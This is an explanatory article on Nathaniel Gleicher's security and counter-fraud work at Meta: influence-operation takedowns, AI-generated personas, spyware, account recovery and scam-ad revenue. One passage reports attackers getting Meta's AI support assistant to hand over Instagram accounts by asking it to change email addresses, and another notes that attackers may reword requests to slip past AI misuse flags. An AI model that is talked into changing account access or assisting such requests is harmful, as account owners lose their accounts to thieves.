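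Douek and Jurecic also asked Gleicher about reports that Facebook was slower to remove dangerous content outside the United States. Facebook generally defends delays by saying that acting too soon leaves part of a network in place. Gleicher made this argument in 2019, when the fact-checking site Snopes complained that Facebook had ignored its warnings about a network aimed mainly at Americans. "We've got to take the time to find the whole network," he told NBC News for *Facebook says a pro-Trump media outlet used artificial intelligence*. This argument explains why investigations take time, but not why they would take longer in some countries.

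Two cases in Meta's March 2026 report fit the complaint. Meta caught an Iranian network aimed at Americans when it was new to the company's platforms, while another Iranian operation, with over 700 accounts, had targeted Azerbaijan since 2022. Two cases can't establish a pattern, though, and Meta was also late with the Iranian meme accounts, whose audience was American.

### AI-generated faces, a deepfake and invented journalists

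In December 2019, Facebook removed the network Snopes had complained about, which centered on an outlet called The BL and was also an early test of AI in influence operations. Gleicher announced the takedown in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US* (2019). Facebook linked the network to the Epoch Media Group, publisher of *The Epoch Times*, which denied any connection. According to DFRLab (2019), researchers at two outside organizations had seen some of the accounts before the takedown and published their own analysis.

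The operators had used AI to make profile photos of people who did not exist. In *Facebook Discovers Fakes That Show Evolution of Disinformation* (The New York Times, 2019), Gleicher said this was the first "systemic use" of the technique Facebook had seen. He said it had not made the accounts harder to detect, because the company's systems looked for patterns of behavior. He told NBC News that the fake faces actually made the accounts more likely to be caught. Facebook published no figures to support either claim.

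The network consisted of 610 Facebook accounts, 89 Pages, 156 groups and 72 Instagram accounts. Some of the work was careless. For example, a moderator called "Ellen Dancey" had a man's face. The AI faces may not have helped the network hide, but it still had over 55 million followers when Facebook removed it, about five months after the investigation began.

The second case was a deepfake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky that appeared to show him calling for surrender on March 16, 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A deepfake is a realistic fake made with AI, although Fortune (2022) described this one as a head planted crudely on a motionless body. Gleicher said the video had appeared on a reportedly compromised website, then spread across the internet. According to Engadget's *Facebook removed a deepfake video of Zelensky*, he said Meta had removed it under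 its policy on manipulated media and alerted other platforms.

Meta judged the video by its content. The video broke the rules because it showed Zelensky saying something he had never said, and it would have broken them even if a real person had posted it under their own name. Gleicher's argument about behavior does not help much with such a fake, which can do damage before investigators find any network behind it.

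By 2026 operators were using AI for much more than portraits. Meta's March report attributed one network to the public relations wing of Pakistan's military. The network's accounts posed as journalists and activists from Balochistan, a province of Pakistan, and praised the central government. The operators used AI to pick targets, write posts in English and Urdu, and produce video interviews with journalists who did not exist. But many of the profile pictures were stolen photos of real people.

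Acting on a lead from another company, Meta removed 23 Facebook accounts, 8 Pages and 14 Instagram accounts. About 64,000 accounts followed the Pages, and the operators had spent around $3,000 on ads. Better writing and video had made the characters more convincing, but the operators still needed fake accounts to run the Pages and buy the ads, and those accounts left traces.

This supports what Gleicher said in 2019, and Meta has kept the same position. In its August 2026 report, Meta found generative AI in every CIB network it described, but said behavior and technical traces still exposed such networks. It also warned that the defenders' advantage would probably not last indefinitely. Meta bases these conclusions only on the networks it has caught, and nobody knows how many others have used AI and escaped detection.

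## The wider job at Meta, from spyware to scams

Scammers run networks of fake accounts too, and Gleicher's job at Meta grew to cover them. His titles changed as follows:

- **January 2018:** director of cybersecurity policy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook taps ex-White House cyber official*, although other outlets wrote "head"
- **By December 2019 and still in June 2024:** head of security policy
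- **By 2025:** director and global head of security policy and counter-fraud, according to a speaker page from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance
- **February and March 2026:** global head of counter fraud, in Meta's own announcements

The alliance's 2026 speaker page still lists both parts of the job, so Meta was probably shortening the title. The latest dated source for his position is a Meta statement from March 16, 2026.

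He was working on fraud before it appeared in his title. On June 25, 2024, he gave a keynote called "Fraud & Scams: How the Adversaries are Shifting" at the Global Anti-Scam Summit in Brussels. According to *Nathaniel Gleicher, Meta* (Rogers, 2024), he discussed how the company was tackling online fraudsters.

In remarks published by the East-West Center, Gleicher contrasted his work with much of content moderation, the job of deciding what people may post. He said the adversary he deals with "isn't just making a mistake" but keeps abusing the system on purpose.

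Meta's public reporting, which began in 2017 with influence operations, widened along with his job. According to Meta's list of its disruptions, the company announced action against hackers in Pakistan and Syria in November 2021 and published its first report on surveillance-for-hire a month later. In March 2026 it reported on "nudify" services, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, also covered fraud, terrorist organizations and attempts to misuse the company's own AI models.

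For the AI chapter, Meta studied about a month of requests that its software had flagged as possible hacking. Nearly 92 percent were for code to exploit software flaws, while only 1 percent were about avoiding detection. Meta concluded that AI was mainly helping less skilled people attempt attacks. That may be true of Meta's users, but skilled attackers could be using other models or wording their requests to avoid being flagged.

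### A counterfeit WhatsApp

Surveillance-for-hire companies sell clients the means to spy on chosen people, often journalists, activists and opposition politicians. In *Protecting People From Online Threats In 2022*, Gleicher and Guy Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, argued that the industry greatly increases the number of attackers by supplying powerful tools to anyone who hires it (Rosen and Gleicher, 2022). That year Meta had removed spyware firms from China, Russia, Israel, the United States and India, whose targets lived in almost 200 countries and territories. Rosen and Gleicher thought no single company could handle such a widespread industry and called on democratic governments to regulate it.

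In one case from the August 2026 report, ASIGINT, an Italian spyware company, made a modified version of WhatsApp for iPhones. Meta believes the company tricked people into downloading it from outside websites and from channels that developers use for testing. WhatsApp encrypts messages on their way between phones, but any messaging app has to decrypt a message to display it, so a malicious copy can read what its user reads without exploiting a flaw in the real WhatsApp.

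WhatsApp's security team identified about 200 people, mostly in Italy, who might have installed the fake app. It logged them out, warned them and urged them to replace the fake with the official app. Meta also disabled Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to ASIGINT, shared its findings with other companies and sent ASIGINT a formal legal demand to stop. Meta did not say who ASIGINT's client was.

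Such measures may not work for long. Meta has tracked the spyware maker Cytrox since 2021, and governments have imposed sanctions on its parent company, Intellexa, but Meta still caught Cytrox using fake accounts to run tests on Messenger and Instagram. This supports Rosen and Gleicher's view that platforms can't stop the industry alone, but also suggests that government action may not be enough.

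### Adversarial design

In another post that month, *Designing Account Security Across Our Apps*, Gleicher and Jimena Almendares (2022), then Meta's head of support, discussed what they called adversarial design. This means building a product while constantly asking how someone might abuse it.

They applied it to people who are locked out of their accounts. Meta needs enough proof of identity to stop a thief from posing as the owner and using the recovery process to steal the account, but if it demands too much, the real owner can't get back in.

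People were twice as likely to recover a Facebook account if their email address and phone number were up to date. But one in four compromised accounts Meta examined had been lost after an attacker took over the owner's email address or phone number. Meta could also ask for a copy of an ID, or send a code to a device that had logged in before. These checks stop some thieves, but also stop owners who have no ID to hand or have lost the device.

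In 2022 Meta let some people recover accounts through an address or number that had recently been removed. With this and other changes, Meta helped eight times more people a day who had lost access to their listed contacts than it had in 2021. The option helps an owner whose attacker has changed the address, but it could also help an attacker whose address the owner has just deleted. Gleicher and Almendares didn't say how many thieves recovered accounts this way, so it's hard to judge how well Meta balanced the two. In 2026 attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to change the email address, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026), though nothing ties Gleicher to that product.

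A stolen account is also useful for fraud. Rosen and Gleicher wrote that advertising fraud often starts when someone breaks into the personal account of a person who manages a business's Facebook Page. Thieves can also use a stolen account to defraud the owner's friends. In October 2024, hackers locked a Canadian air force recruiter out of her Facebook account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. A former colleague who trusted her lost C$40,000. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account offline.

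### From a post or an ad to a payment

Meta divides an organized scam into five stages, which it calls the Fraud Attack Chain:

1. **Build infrastructure:** the scammers organize people, devices and ways to receive money.
2. **Prepare digital assets:** they create or steal accounts and register web addresses.
3. **Engage:** they contact people and win their trust, often moving them to another service.
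4. **Execute:** they take money, passwords or personal data.
5. **Clean up:** they launder the money, close accounts and reuse what they can.

One network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages, centered in Nigeria, mainly targeted Americans. Its operators filled Facebook groups with AI-generated religious and political images and celebrity bait. When someone responded, the operators told them they had won a prize and moved the conversation off Facebook. They then asked for personal details, followed by a fee to be paid in gift cards.

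Other scams start with an ad. A network of over 10,000 accounts and other assets advertised government benefits and home-improvement rebates to people aged 50 and over, then sent them to scam websites.

A platform has the most control over a scam before the conversation moves elsewhere. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts from Pakistan, which it thought someone was storing for later scams. The accounts had posted little or nothing, so Meta had hardly any behavior to examine, but many had Hindi names that no Hindi speaker would use. Some of the names were unpronounceable strings of repeated letters.

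Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) describes a Messenger feature that alerts some users when a chat with a new contact looks like a common scam, such as a suspicious job offer. It also invites them to share recent messages for an AI review. The review happens only if the user agrees, and by then the scammer may already have won their trust.

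Once the target moves to another app, Meta can't see the conversation, and a bank or payment company has a better chance of stopping the money. Waiting for complaints doesn't work well either. The prize scam began with posts that looked like ordinary junk. Another network, run from Uganda, impersonated animal-rescue charities, and many donors never learned they had been cheated.

### Why Gleicher wants companies to share information

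In Vienna on March 16, 2026, Meta, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and other companies signed a voluntary accord against scams. In Meta's announcement, Gleicher argued that the response has to be collective because scammers "exploit gaps between companies and platforms." He gave similar advice in 2016, when he said the United States should work with other countries against Russian hacking.

Some of Meta's cases support him. The National Elder Fraud Coordination Center gave the company email addresses linked to fraud, which Meta used to trace more than 2,000 accounts that were drawing members of the West African diaspora into investment and other scams. The accounts' activity on Facebook and Instagram was mostly preparation, so Meta might not have recognized it without the tip. The lead for the benefits ads also came from a partner, and Meta then shared the websites it had blocked.

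In May 2026, Meta worked with the US Justice Department, Thai police and several companies against scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminals force trafficked people to run scams. Meta removed over 1.4 million accounts, Pages and groups. Coinbase froze more than $3 million in cryptocurrency, Microsoft suspended about 20,000 accounts, and SpaceX cut off thousands of Starlink satellite kits. Police arrested 63 people.

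Smaller operations work the same way. In February 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it had helped British and Nigerian police against a suspected scam center in Nigeria, whose members posed as cryptocurrency traders and filled Facebook groups with fake testimonials. Police arrested seven people and recovered 26 phones, 42 SIM cards and a laptop. Gleicher welcomed the partnership. By October, Meta and 14 other technology companies were working with police from ten countries against West African networks, according to Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026).

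It is less clear that these operations reduce fraud overall. Meta saw signs that pressure on the compounds had moved scam activity to other countries. Sharing information also can't fix a problem created by a company's own choices, and Meta alone decides which ads it sells.

### What Meta earned from scam ads

In 2025 Meta removed over 159 million scam ads, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them. It also took down 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts associated with scam centers.

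Reuters had published very different figures that November, based on internal documents (the story is reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and banned medical products. Staff estimated that Meta showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year.

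The daily figure of 15 billion counts viewings, while the 159 million counts ads removed. Meta can show one ad to thousands of people, so the gap between the figures doesn't show that it removed only a tiny fraction of its scam ads. The large number of removals also doesn't show that users saw few of them.

According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only when its software calculated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud. Suspected scammers below that threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more to win Meta's ad auctions. Meta meant the higher prices to deter them, though it earned more from each ad they still bought. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, about $135 million.

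Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. He also said the 0.15 percent was not a hard limit, and that tests of the higher prices had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced ad revenue. User reports of scam ads had fallen 58 percent in 18 months. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questioned how much a fall in reports meant when Meta had failed to act on so many valid ones. In 2023, staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of valid reports about scammers' messages.

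China provides better evidence of what Meta could do when it tried. In 2024 a special team cut the share of Meta's China revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 19 percent to 9 percent in about six months. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 percent. Stone said the team was always temporary and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had not ordered it shut down.

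Meta has since promised that verified advertisers will bring in 90 percent of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70 percent in March. It says the rest will come from low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop. Checking identities should make it harder for banned advertisers to return under new names. But it doesn't prove that an advertiser is honest, and a thief who hijacks a verified business's account can still advertise under its name. Unverified advertisers would also still bring in 10 percent of ad revenue, or about $16 billion at 2024 levels.

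Pressure on Meta continued in February 2026, when a bipartisan group in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked the company to explain how it plans to prevent fraud. In October, ISD's *Grandma got her gun* (2026) reported that ads for fake gun permits were reaching millions of people, often seniors and veterans. On December 3, the European Union accused Meta in preliminary findings of failing to protect users from scam ads, according to Digital Journal's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026). The EU wants better checks on advertisers and an easier way to report scams, according to Abdullahi's *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram* (2026).

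### Gleicher's part in advertising decisions

There is no public evidence that Gleicher set, approved or opposed the 95 percent threshold or the revenue limit. Reuters did not name him in its November 2025 story. It attributed the decisions to Meta's leadership and the executives in charge of enforcing its rules, who had presented a plan to Zuckerberg. Advertising enforcement has also had its own managers, such as Rob Leathern, who led what Meta called business integrity until 2019, according to Fortune (2025).

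His team did work on related questions. Eric Ohlsen, a manager on Meta's security policy team, measures the impact of scams, deals with regulators and helps develop anti-scam policy, according to an RSA Conference speaker biography. In late 2024, Singapore police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and staff found that only 23 percent broke Meta's rules as written. The others included fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as big technology companies. It is unknown whether Gleicher or his team wrote those rules.
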